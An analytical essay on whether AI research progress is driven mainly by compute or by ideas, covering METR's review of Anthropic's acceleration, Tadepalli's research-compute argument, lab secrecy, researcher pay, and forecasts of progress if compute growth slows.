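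Counts of lines of code have similar problems. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day by the second quarter of 2026, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR suggested in July that AI might write more than twice as many lines for the same job, or that staff were producing a lot of code they wouldn't previously have thought worth writing. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people are bad at judging their own speed-up.

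If AI made labour only two or three times as productive, that gain alone can't explain a doubling of overall progress under Cotra's assumptions. Either the index overstates the acceleration or some other input also grew.

### Tadepalli's case for research compute

Karthik Tadepalli thinks the other input was research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (28 November 2026), Tadepalli argued that a company whose researchers can suddenly write many more experiments has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Counting those chips separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

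He uses Greenblatt's rule, with its exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. Suppose AI multiplies labour by K. Every research chip is then more useful than before, so the company adds chips until the last one is worth only what it costs. If chips cost the same however many it uses, and each unit of progress is worth the same, that point comes when research compute has also grown by a factor of K. Progress then becomes

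K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55 per cent of the speed-up and compute 45 per cent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the last step. Dividing METR's 80 per cent in these proportions credits AI labour with 44 per cent of the acceleration and research compute with 36, and leaves 20 unexplained.

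The staff surveys would also be easier to believe if research compute grew in step with labour. For methods to be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, labour would then need to have grown only 2.5 to 3 times. If research compute stayed on its old path, the same speedup would require labour to have grown about 5 to 7 times, using Greenblatt's exponents.

However, Tadepalli inferred the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives and did not observe it. His result is sensitive to the price of extra chips, which a company has to buy in a tight market or take from final training and customers. Letting that price rise in the same formula gives these results:

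| Assumption about research compute | AI labour's share of the acceleration |
|---|---|
| The price of an extra chip stays constant | 44% |
| It rises by 15 per cent each time research compute doubles | 50% |
| It doubles each time research compute doubles | 62% |
| It rises 2.5-fold each time research compute doubles | 64% |
| Research compute grows no faster than before | 80% |

A fairly modest rise in the price of chips, or a delay in increasing research compute, would therefore bring AI's share back above half. By this formula, the share stays below half only if Anthropic has made nearly three-quarters of the ideal increase in research compute. Tadepalli responds that such companies are constantly deciding where chips go, so a year is plenty of time to adjust.

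He sets a different threshold for his critics. He calculates that labour would supply 80 per cent of the combined contribution of labour and compute only if the price of chips rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment. The 80 per cent leaves out the unexplained fifth of the acceleration, which is why the table gives 64 per cent for the first case. If labour and compute are complements, labour's share of the combined contribution stays below 75 per cent even when the price quadruples with each doubling.

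AI's share of the combined contribution also depends on the exponents. In Tadepalli's basic case, labour's part of that contribution equals its exponent, so AI's share is below half if the exponent is below 0.625. Company budgets suggest an exponent of about a third, which would cut AI's share to 27 per cent, though that exponent may be too low.

Anthropic's spending gives his assumption some support. Going by its share filing and Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, the company probably spent more on compute for research and training in the first half of 2026 than in the whole previous year. Serving customers took less than a third of the total, so switching all of it over would have raised research and training compute by at most half. The increase must have come mainly from new chips.

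But these are dollar figures that include final training runs, and Tadepalli's argument requires research compute to have grown faster than before, not just rapidly. Research compute had been growing quickly for years, and much of that growth went into maintaining the old pace of progress as ideas got harder to find. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing how companies allocate their compute. Comparable figures from before and after October 2025 would test his assumption directly.

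METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra research chips because AI had made them more useful, it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips without AI, so it is reasonable to credit AI with the effect of both. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have done this. His own division of the credit is more informative about what would happen if chips were limited. With K equal to 3, algorithmic progress becomes three times as fast if research compute also triples, but only 1.8 times as fast if it doesn't. That is why he thinks his result strengthens the case for regulating research compute.

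The attribution also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra notes that an acceleration due to more compute or other inputs would not count. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the policy's early-warning threshold.

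### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

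Taken at face value, this favours the compute view, because plentiful AI-written code did not speed up progress and more compute apparently did. It also fits the view of some observers, reported in *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues), that AI help with research is an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

But Google's labour may not have grown enough for a good test. About 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Suppose the other 12 per cent had once taken 12 per cent of researchers' time, and AI now does that work unaided. Labour would rise by about 14 per cent, and by Greenblatt's rule algorithmic progress would speed up by only about 7 per cent, too little to notice on a capability index. AI also helps with the other 88 per cent, so the true effect is probably larger, but the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of how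 large.

AI could also be contributing a lot even if the rate is steady. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a sceptical essay on self-improving AI, Naam (2026) argues that companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace, because progress keeps getting harder. If so, Google's index might have slowed without better AI. Naam calculated in September that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

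The difference between Google and Anthropic could also reflect how good their AI was rather than how short they were of chips, since a company with weaker coding agents would be expected to get less research labour from them. A DeepMind employee who worked on model training told Axios that Google had not made coding agents a priority while it was defending its search business against ChatGPT (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). Argon's result was above trend relative to Google's own past, but according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, it entered an outside index of model quality in ninth place.

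Google's account then changed, at least in emphasis. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that Google's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview published on 29 November. AI's contribution may have grown during the autumn. Alternatively, the two accounts may be compatible, because the October finding concerned the measured rate of progress, and Kavukcuoglu could call AI a major factor without claiming that progress had sped up. His remark isn't enough to establish which explanation is right.

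Both companies have a stake in this evidence. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR's findings came out, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Faster progress might attract investors, though it also invites regulation. Google chose its own index and its own explanation for Argon's score. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepts free use of AI companies' models and depends on those companies for access. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

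The evidence covers two companies, one examined from outside, so it can't separate the effect of AI labour from everything else that differed between them. Anthropic's case is still reasonably good evidence that extra labour can speed up research when a company has plenty of chips and is buying more. Neither case shows what the same labour would achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

### What researchers say they lack

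Researchers mostly report more than one shortage. One person at Anthropic described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", a remark Barlark quotes from Tadepalli's post. Another said that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. A third said that using Claude let staff try many more experiments at once.

These remarks support Tadepalli's view that AI labour increases the demand for research compute. A researcher who now has time to test ten ideas instead of one may need up to ten times as many chips. The remarks also suggest that promising ideas are easy to produce and usually fail, since nobody would test ten at once if the first were likely to work. But the first researcher said that ideas were in short supply, as well as compute. AI seems to have removed much of the work between having an idea and testing it, which is separate from the two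 inputs people usually argue about, compute and ideas.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and according to Barlark, this finding covered compute for experiments. It doesn't necessarily contradict the researcher who felt short of compute. Anthropic can keep adding chips, so its progress may continue to speed up even if each researcher always wants more than they have.

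Elsewhere, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team pointed to data, and Ilya Sutskever to several shortages at once. All of these people work at or run companies with far more chips than a university has, so their answers show what becomes scarce once compute is fairly plentiful. Those answers may understate the shortage of ideas, because a researcher waiting for chips knows what is missing but can't easily tell how much faster the work would go with a method nobody has thought of.

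## What secrecy and researchers' pay reveal about the value of ideas

AI companies have grown secretive about their methods, and Meta has offered a few researchers packages worth $100 million or more. People who see ideas as the binding constraint argue that these companies, which know the field best, wouldn't pay so much for good ideas or guard them so closely if they could easily come up with others. But the price of an idea depends on its value to the buyer as well as on how rare such ideas are. Even a minor improvement is worth a great deal to a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips.

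### What companies keep to themselves

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave the model's test results at length but left out its size, design, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving them out. Its paper on GPT-3 three years earlier had included most of these details.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had followed with stricter vetting of papers, based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and that authors often had to convince several colleagues a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine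 us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". DeepMind replied that early decisions save its staff wasted work and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council on Foreign Relations that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He didn't explain the figure, and he had a reason to stress the value of such secrets because he was asking the US government to help protect American companies from Chinese industrial espionage.

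Amodei was not arguing that chips matter less than ideas. In the same talk he restated the scaling hypothesis. When the host asked what could stop progress, he put an interruption to the chip supply first and a stock-market fall that cut off funding second. His third worry was that training models on their own reasoning might prove less general than it seemed, perhaps because some insights were missing.

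Anthropic also had a competitive reason for redacting most of METR's best evidence. METR quotes the company's description of the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee in Britain, asked to see the full version. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, accepting in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, but calling this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne replied the same day, under the same title (Byrne, 2026), and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a parliamentary committee can read commercial secrets without publishing them.

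It isn't clear how many of these secrets are research ideas. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A rival that learned how Anthropic divides its chips could copy the division without learning any new method. That knowledge might still be worth a lot, because OpenAI differed from others in 2020 mostly in deciding which known method to give far more compute.

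Anthropic said the gains it could identify behind the jump in its Mythos model's abilities came from human research, done without significant help from AI, but it withheld the details as too sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the advance came from one large idea or many small ones, or how much a bigger training run contributed.

### Lawsuits over trade secrets

Companies have begun to defend their secrets in court. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (October 2026) attribute this to fierce competition for AI engineers and the weak protection that other intellectual-property law offers for AI. The second reason has little to do with how scarce ideas are. A drug company can patent a molecule and then publish it, but an AI company usually can't stop others from using a training trick it has published, so it may keep even a modest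 one secret.

The lawsuits so far haven't established the value of any training method. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI without letting xAI amend its complaint again. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not made a plausible case that OpenAI knowingly acquired or used secrets from former xAI employees. The ruling was based on OpenAI's conduct and didn't decide whether the information was valuable. Apple sued OpenAI and two former employees the following month. It alleges that one of them kept a company laptop and downloaded dozens of confidential files about hardware, according to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft of trade secrets* (2026).

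### What Meta offered

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was being dishonest, that only a few people in senior roles had received offers on that scale, and that those offers weren't simply signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta, said the report that they had received a $100 million bonus was fake news.

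The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal put it at up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, assuming top bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. A Meta spokesman called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta a few months later on terms that neither side disclosed, so the $1.5 billion figure does not show what Meta actually paid him. In September 2026 he told colleagues that he was leaving, according to *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed the Journal's reporting.

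Pay stayed very high after that summer. *Meta内部"K型分裂"加剧*, a Chinese-language article by 杨 from July 2026, reports nine-figure packages for Meta's top AI executives and researchers. Meta offered some staff up to $500,000 in extra shares for staying, while other employees were expecting layoffs.

### Spending on staff and on compute

Individual pay offers reveal little about a company's total spending on researchers. Epoch AI has separated staff costs from compute for MiniMax and Z.ai, using documents the companies published when they sold shares. For Anthropic, it could estimate only total spending other than compute.

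| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Staff as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Under $2.9 billion | Under 41% |

The staff figures for the two Chinese companies cover all employees, so researchers' share must be smaller. Anthropic's $2.9 billion covers everything except compute, including rent and marketing. That figure comes from press reports of the company's projections. If those projections left out pay in stock, as such figures often do, staff could cost more than the table shows.

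All three companies probably spent more on chips for research and training than on people. That doesn't show that chips are the binding constraint, which depends on how much one more unit of an input would add, not on total spending. A company that spends well shifts money between staff and chips until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues set each input's exponent equal to its share of spending. By that rule, 1 per cent more compute would speed up MiniMax's research by about 0.75 per cent and 1 per cent more staff would speed it up by about 0.25 per cent, but the extra compute would cost three times as much as the extra staff.

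The rule assumes that companies can buy as much of each input as they like at the going price, but they often can't. Suppliers ration advanced chips, and a researcher like Andrew Tulloch has no exact substitute. A company that would buy more chips at today's price if it could values them above that price, so its accounts understate how short of compute it is. The same applies to researchers if it can't find enough good ones.

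### High pay when chips are scarce

If a researcher finds a way to get 5 per cent more out of a computing cluster that costs $1 billion, the company saves nearly $50 million. That would justify a very large salary even if chips were the only thing limiting its progress. The improvement is worth most to a company that can't get more chips at any price.

Current budgets are much bigger. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so a 5 per cent improvement across all of it would have saved about $425 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, says only that they are in the hundreds of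 billions, and points out that Anthropic's annual revenue would also have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Saving 1 per cent of $800 billion would be worth $8 billion, more than five times the largest sum reported for Tulloch.

Meta's $1.5 billion offer to Tulloch looks less extravagant on the same comparison. Spread over six years, it comes to $250 million a year. *Meta (NASDAQ: META) Bets Up To $135 Billion On 2026 AI Push* (Prior, 2026) reports that Meta's capital spending in 2025 was $72.2 billion. Tulloch would have covered his cost by making that investment about 0.35 per cent more productive. Few improvements apply to a whole budget, since a method that helps with training may do nothing for serving users, but the required gain is small enough that this hardly matters.

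A shortage of chips raises the value of only some researchers, though. If a company already has a hundred promising ideas waiting for compute, someone who can tell which five to test, or who can test them all on a tenth of the chips, is much more valuable to it than someone who adds more ideas. Meta's nine-figure pay packages for a few people and layoffs for others fit this well. They suggest that judgement about experiments is scarce, even if untested ideas are plentiful. However, many of the staff facing layoffs didn't work on AI models, so the contrast isn't purely between good and ordinary researchers.

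### Skill, rivals and investors

Much of what an experienced researcher knows never appears in a paper, such as how to recognise a training run that is about to fail or which settings to try first. This skill would stay expensive even if every company published all its methods. Most of the methods that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 were public and came from outside DeepSeek, yet few companies could have combined them into a comparable model. High pay may therefore reflect a shortage of people who can carry out ideas rather than a shortage of ideas.

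Hiring can also move an already tested idea from one company to another without adding to what the field knows. Tulloch spent 11 years at Meta, left for OpenAI in 2023, helped to found Thinking Machines Lab and then went back to Meta. Two of his co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, left OpenAI in August 2026, Zoph for Google and Metz for Meta. Even people who keep their old employers' documents private remember which approaches failed. That knowledge is worth paying for because it saves the new employer from repeating the experiments.

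Competition between a few companies pushes pay up further. If hiring a researcher would earn either of two rivals an extra $50 million and cost the other $100 million worth of customers, each should be willing to bid up to $150 million. Only a third of that is the value of the work, and the rest is what the company would lose if its rival hired the researcher.

A famous recruit may also impress investors and attract other recruits. The press treated Tulloch's arrival as a major victory for Meta. Nobody outside the company can say how much of his pay was for his appeal to investors and other recruits.

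Meta's results are a rough test of whether spending on researchers produces progress. About a year after the hiring spree, its Muse Spark system still trailed the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the main benchmarks, and Mark Zuckerberg admitted that work on AI agents had gone more slowly than he expected. By September 2026 Meta had released competitive models. The company had plenty of chips throughout, so the early disappointment counts a little against the simple versions of both theories, that compute limits progress and that ideas do. But Meta executives privately described the new AI organisation's launch as terrible, and the Harvard professor Amy Edmondson blamed a failure of basic management, which could have wasted both the researchers and the chips.

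### What secrecy costs

A company can keep a method secret by not publishing it, which costs far less than hiring a star researcher. It will therefore withhold any method that might help a rival more than publication would help the company. Secrecy shows only that a method has at least a little value.

That minimum is above zero. Researchers build careers on publications, and DeepMind's restrictions angered some of its staff. The company also loses whatever outsiders would have added to the work. The chief executive of the start-up Iris.ai warned that DeepMind's rules would stifle innovation, though start-ups that rely on free research from large companies have an interest in saying so. Anthropic's redactions have also reduced its credibility somewhat, since it now has to ask legislators to accept conclusions they can't check.

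DeepMind's reported six-month delay in publishing is more informative than a permanent ban would be, because it suggests that the company expected most of the benefit of secrecy to come early. If it had expected a method to keep it ahead for years, it would have had little reason to share the method with rivals after six months. But the delay may equally have been a compromise with scientists who wanted to publish at once.

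### Methods that companies still publish

Anthropic published all its early work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that this research had no commercial value for about its first four years, and called it a public good. Cases like this are consistent with inferring from companies' secrecy that the ideas they withhold are valuable, because a company gives little away when it publishes something that wouldn't help a rival's products.

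DeepSeek is harder to explain on that view, because it published the design of V3 and the methods that let it train the model on so few chips, which a competitor would want. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained his reasons in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, saying that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing fast, that the lasting advantage lies in a team that keeps learning, and that technical people find it rewarding when others follow their work. If he is right, DeepSeek lost little by publishing, because its rivals would have caught up anyway, and it gained a reputation that helps it recruit.

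A company in DeepSeek's position also has less to lose by sharing its methods. It doesn't have enough chips to serve most of the world's users, and it already reveals its models' design by letting anyone download them. Outside engineers then improve the software that runs them. OpenAI and Google have enough chips to profit from a new method themselves, so each gives up more by sharing it. The companies' policies may therefore differ because some have more compute to use an idea with, while they largely agree about how hard ideas are to find.

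Companies can also misjudge the value of what they publish. Google released the Transformer paper in 2017, when nobody had trained a Transformer large enough to show most of its advantage, and competitors built their businesses on it. Managers decide whether to keep an idea secret based on what they believe it is worth at the time. They are most likely to underestimate a method whose gain grows with compute, because the gain looks modest in the experiments they have seen. Large companies are more careful now, so the methods they publish probably tend to be ones they consider less valuable. Judging the importance of ideas from those papers alone would therefore underestimate it.

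### The price of a single idea

High pay and secrecy are good evidence against the extreme compute view, in which good ideas and the people who have them are so plentiful that nobody would pay much for either. But they can't show that ideas limit progress more than chips do, because either a shortage of ideas or a very large stock of chips would make ideas and researchers expensive.

A price is even less informative about the replaceability of one idea. As a rough guide, the most a rival should pay for a method that reduces its compute costs is

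V = s × B × T

where s is the share of the compute bill that the method saves, B is the monthly bill, and T is the number of months before the rival would have had the method anyway. Anthropic's R&D compute cost about $340 million a month in 2025. For a rival with that budget, a method that saves 5 per cent and arrives six months early is worth about $100 million. So is one that saves 20 per cent and arrives six weeks early, or one that saves 1 per cent and arrives two and a half years early.

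Any of the three could be one of Amodei's "$100 million secrets". A 5 per cent saving is about the size of a typical record in the nanoGPT speedrun, whose contributors publish their improvements for free. The price is the same in all three cases, but the delay without the idea ranges from six weeks to two and a half years, so we can't work out the delay from the price.

The value also rises with the budget. Amodei said in the same talk that what companies were willing to spend on a model had been growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a few lines of code worth $100 million in 2025 would have been worth $10 million a year earlier, assuming they saved the same percentage of the budget and rivals took just as long to get them.

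## What happens to progress if compute growth slows

Nearly all the evidence on compute and ideas comes from years when both were growing rapidly. A slowdown in compute would help separate their effects. Forecasters disagree about whether ideas would then become the main source of progress, slow down along with compute, or shift towards methods that need fewer chips.

### How fast compute is growing

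Training compute for the leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, compared with 4.1-fold for the wider group of notable models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November). The world's supply is growing more slowly, with the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023.

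Training runs can't keep growing 5-fold a year for long while the world's supply of AI compute grows 2.5-fold, because a run's share of the supply would double every year. If that share were 1 per cent today, it would reach 100 per cent in less than seven years.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand their compute faster than the world's supply has grown because other organisations still use most of it. Epoch AI expects the top companies may hold a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on total chip production. Developers have also lengthened their training runs about 1.4-fold a year. Very long runs commit a company to ageing chips and methods, so Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months. Leading models should reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from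 5-fold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

Several physical limits affect how fast companies can add computing capacity. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million US homes. A site that size takes about two years to build and needs a grid connection or its own generators before it can run. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the capacity of the largest site would grow only about 2.2-fold a year, though companies can spread a run over several sites.

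To make an AI chip, manufacturers have to mount stacks of fast memory right beside the processor, a step called advanced packaging. Few companies make this memory or do this packaging at scale, and a shortage of either holds up finished chips even when processors are plentiful.

Money may be the firmest limit. The cost of leading training runs has risen about 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much computing power each year. Together these produce the 5-fold annual growth in training compute. If companies stopped increasing their budgets, it would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

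Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. If chip prices keep improving at the present rate, spending would have to rise by about two-thirds a year to keep the supply of new chips growing 2.5-fold annually. It would reach $4.7 trillion in three years and $13 trillion in five, more than a tenth of the world's current economic output. Some slowdown within five years therefore seems very likely unless chips start getting cheaper much faster.

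### Ideas as the main source of progress

Ilya Sutskever made the best-known case for this outcome in his November 2025 interview with Patel. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research, though with much bigger computers. The supply of text for pre-training is finite, and he doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. Models still generalise much worse than people, who can learn from far fewer examples. He also thought the success of scaling had drawn everyone into the same approach, so that there were now more companies than ideas.

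Sutskever was talking about what compute can achieve, not how much of it companies will have. If he is right, ideas become the constraint even with plentiful chips. He also has a stake in the argument, since his company has far less compute than OpenAI and is relying on new research. After the interview, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and that progress wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder (2025).

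That makes the prediction hard to test with benchmark scores. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Existing methods were clearly still raising scores in late 2026, but Sutskever hadn't said they would stop. A better test would be whether models learn new skills from as few examples as people do.

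More direct evidence comes from Anson Ho, who observed for Epoch AI that capabilities rose in a year when training compute hardly grew. Methods that work better at larger scale probably didn't cause the rise, because they should bring little extra gain when training runs stay the same size. But companies' research compute was still growing. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to nearly double in 2025. So ideas can raise capability when final training runs stop growing, but that year doesn't show what would happen if compute for experiments stopped growing too.

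A software intelligence explosion would be the extreme case. In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether one occurs, more than all the other parameters combined.

### A slowdown in both

Whitfill and colleagues derived the opposite forecast from two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute, and E is research compute. The function F converts effective compute into time horizon. A larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly, and λ measures how much extra research compute helps.

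Suppose research compute grows at a steady rate g. Algorithmic efficiency then settles into growing at (λ/β)·g. If it grew faster than that, new ideas would become harder to find more quickly than the extra compute could make up for, and its growth would slow again. If training compute also grows at g, the time horizon grows at

γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

where γ is the response of time horizon to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Since everything in this expression is multiplied by g, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

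The equations leave out research labour, so they rule out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues also ran a version that included human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI were growing 1.6-fold a year, but not AI researchers. In that version, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, rather than in 2029 on the earlier trend. If AI has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. Delays also lengthen if extra compute brings diminishing returns, for which there is weak evidence. A one-week time horizon would then arrive seven years late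 instead of two.

The dates now look too late, because progress sped up after the forecast. METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025 without faster growth in training compute. Under the model's equations, this could happen only if research compute grew faster, as Tadepalli argues it did. If AI labour caused the speedup, the model is missing an input that could also soften a future slowdown.

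Forethought gives a separate reason to expect progress in ideas to slow if compute growth slows, based on the experiments on scale-dependent methods. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that as training runs grew between 2017 and 2025, methods became 21,400 times as efficient, measured against an LSTM. Forethought calculates that with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, about an hour on one H100, the gain would have been only 155-fold, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from the Transformer, so progress at this scale would have been very slow without it.

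The 21,400-fold figure is probably too high, since the paper's later version roughly halved its estimate for 2012 to 2023. Using the comparison as a forecast is also problematic because it fixes compute at a tiny amount, where scale-dependent methods help least. A company already training at the 2025 scale in 2017 could have gained the full 21,400-fold by adopting the same methods, without any growth in compute. The effect of a future slowdown depends on how much new methods would help at the scale companies have reached by then, which nobody knows.

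Forethought argues that if each increase in scale makes a new set of methods worthwhile, the methods available at 10²⁷ FLOP may be much better or much worse than those found at smaller scales, so past methods are a poor guide to future ones. If compute stopped growing, researchers would still have only the current set to explore, and they would eventually use up its best ideas.

### Davidson's objection to the fixed-compute argument

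Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that growth in compute inflates estimates of algorithmic progress, but thinks the effect is small if companies measure progress every year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the inflation with invented numbers. Suppose researchers discover mixture of experts when training runs use 10²² FLOP, and companies then scale up to 10²⁵. If the method's gain grows from 1.1-fold to 4-fold over that range, counting the full 4-fold gain as algorithmic progress greatly overstates what researchers could have achieved with fixed compute.

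Over a single year, compute grows much less. Davidson imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, using better methods. He then compares two ways of measuring the improvement:

| Compute used with the 2026 methods | Compute the 2025 methods would need to match the result | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (2026 scale) | 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3-fold |
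| 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (2025 scale) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5-fold |

The lower figure is the relevant one if compute is fixed, because it is calculated with the new methods using no more compute than the old ones did. Davidson guesses that rumours of 10-fold yearly gains inside companies come from the calculation that gives the higher figure, so they need only a modest correction.

Even a modest correction could matter, though, because the estimates lie close to the usual threshold for an explosion, which is a return to research (the growth of efficiency relative to effort) of 1. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5-fold is 24 per cent less growth than 3.3-fold. If research effort triples each year, Davidson's numbers give a return of 1.10 before the correction and 0.83 after it. His numbers are only illustrative, so this doesn't show that an explosion is impossible.

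The correction also holds constant only the compute used to compare the methods. Researchers in 2026 would still have had more research compute than in 2025, and without it they might not have found all the new methods. Yearly measurement also doesn't improve long-run estimates from published models.

Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed for the second row of the table, including how well each year's methods perform at different amounts of compute and how well new methods perform with the previous year's compute. The same request comes up in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast in which he and James Tillman discuss why only AI companies hold the evidence that would settle the question.

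### A shift towards efficiency

A shortage of chips makes methods that save compute more valuable, so researchers may put more effort into finding them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time-horizon measure, predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms will partly offset the slowdown.

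DeepSeek is the usual example of progress with less compute, because Epoch AI credits the company's methods with achieving frontier performance without frontier compute. But DeepSeek borrowed most of those methods from other organisations, which a worldwide compute slowdown would also affect.

Companies also already have a strong incentive to save compute, since even small percentage savings are worth a lot to them. There is little reason to think that researchers have been neglecting efficiency and that a shortage could therefore bring large, quick gains.

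The shift could still change which methods researchers find, if they turn to ones that suit the current scale, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Past experience may therefore understate how much progress is possible without growth in compute. No leading company has had to work this way for long, so the size of this effect is a guess.

### Whether enough different ideas would be available

Both a return to research and a shift towards efficiency need a supply of ideas beyond the current approach. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 to look for signs that this supply is shrinking.

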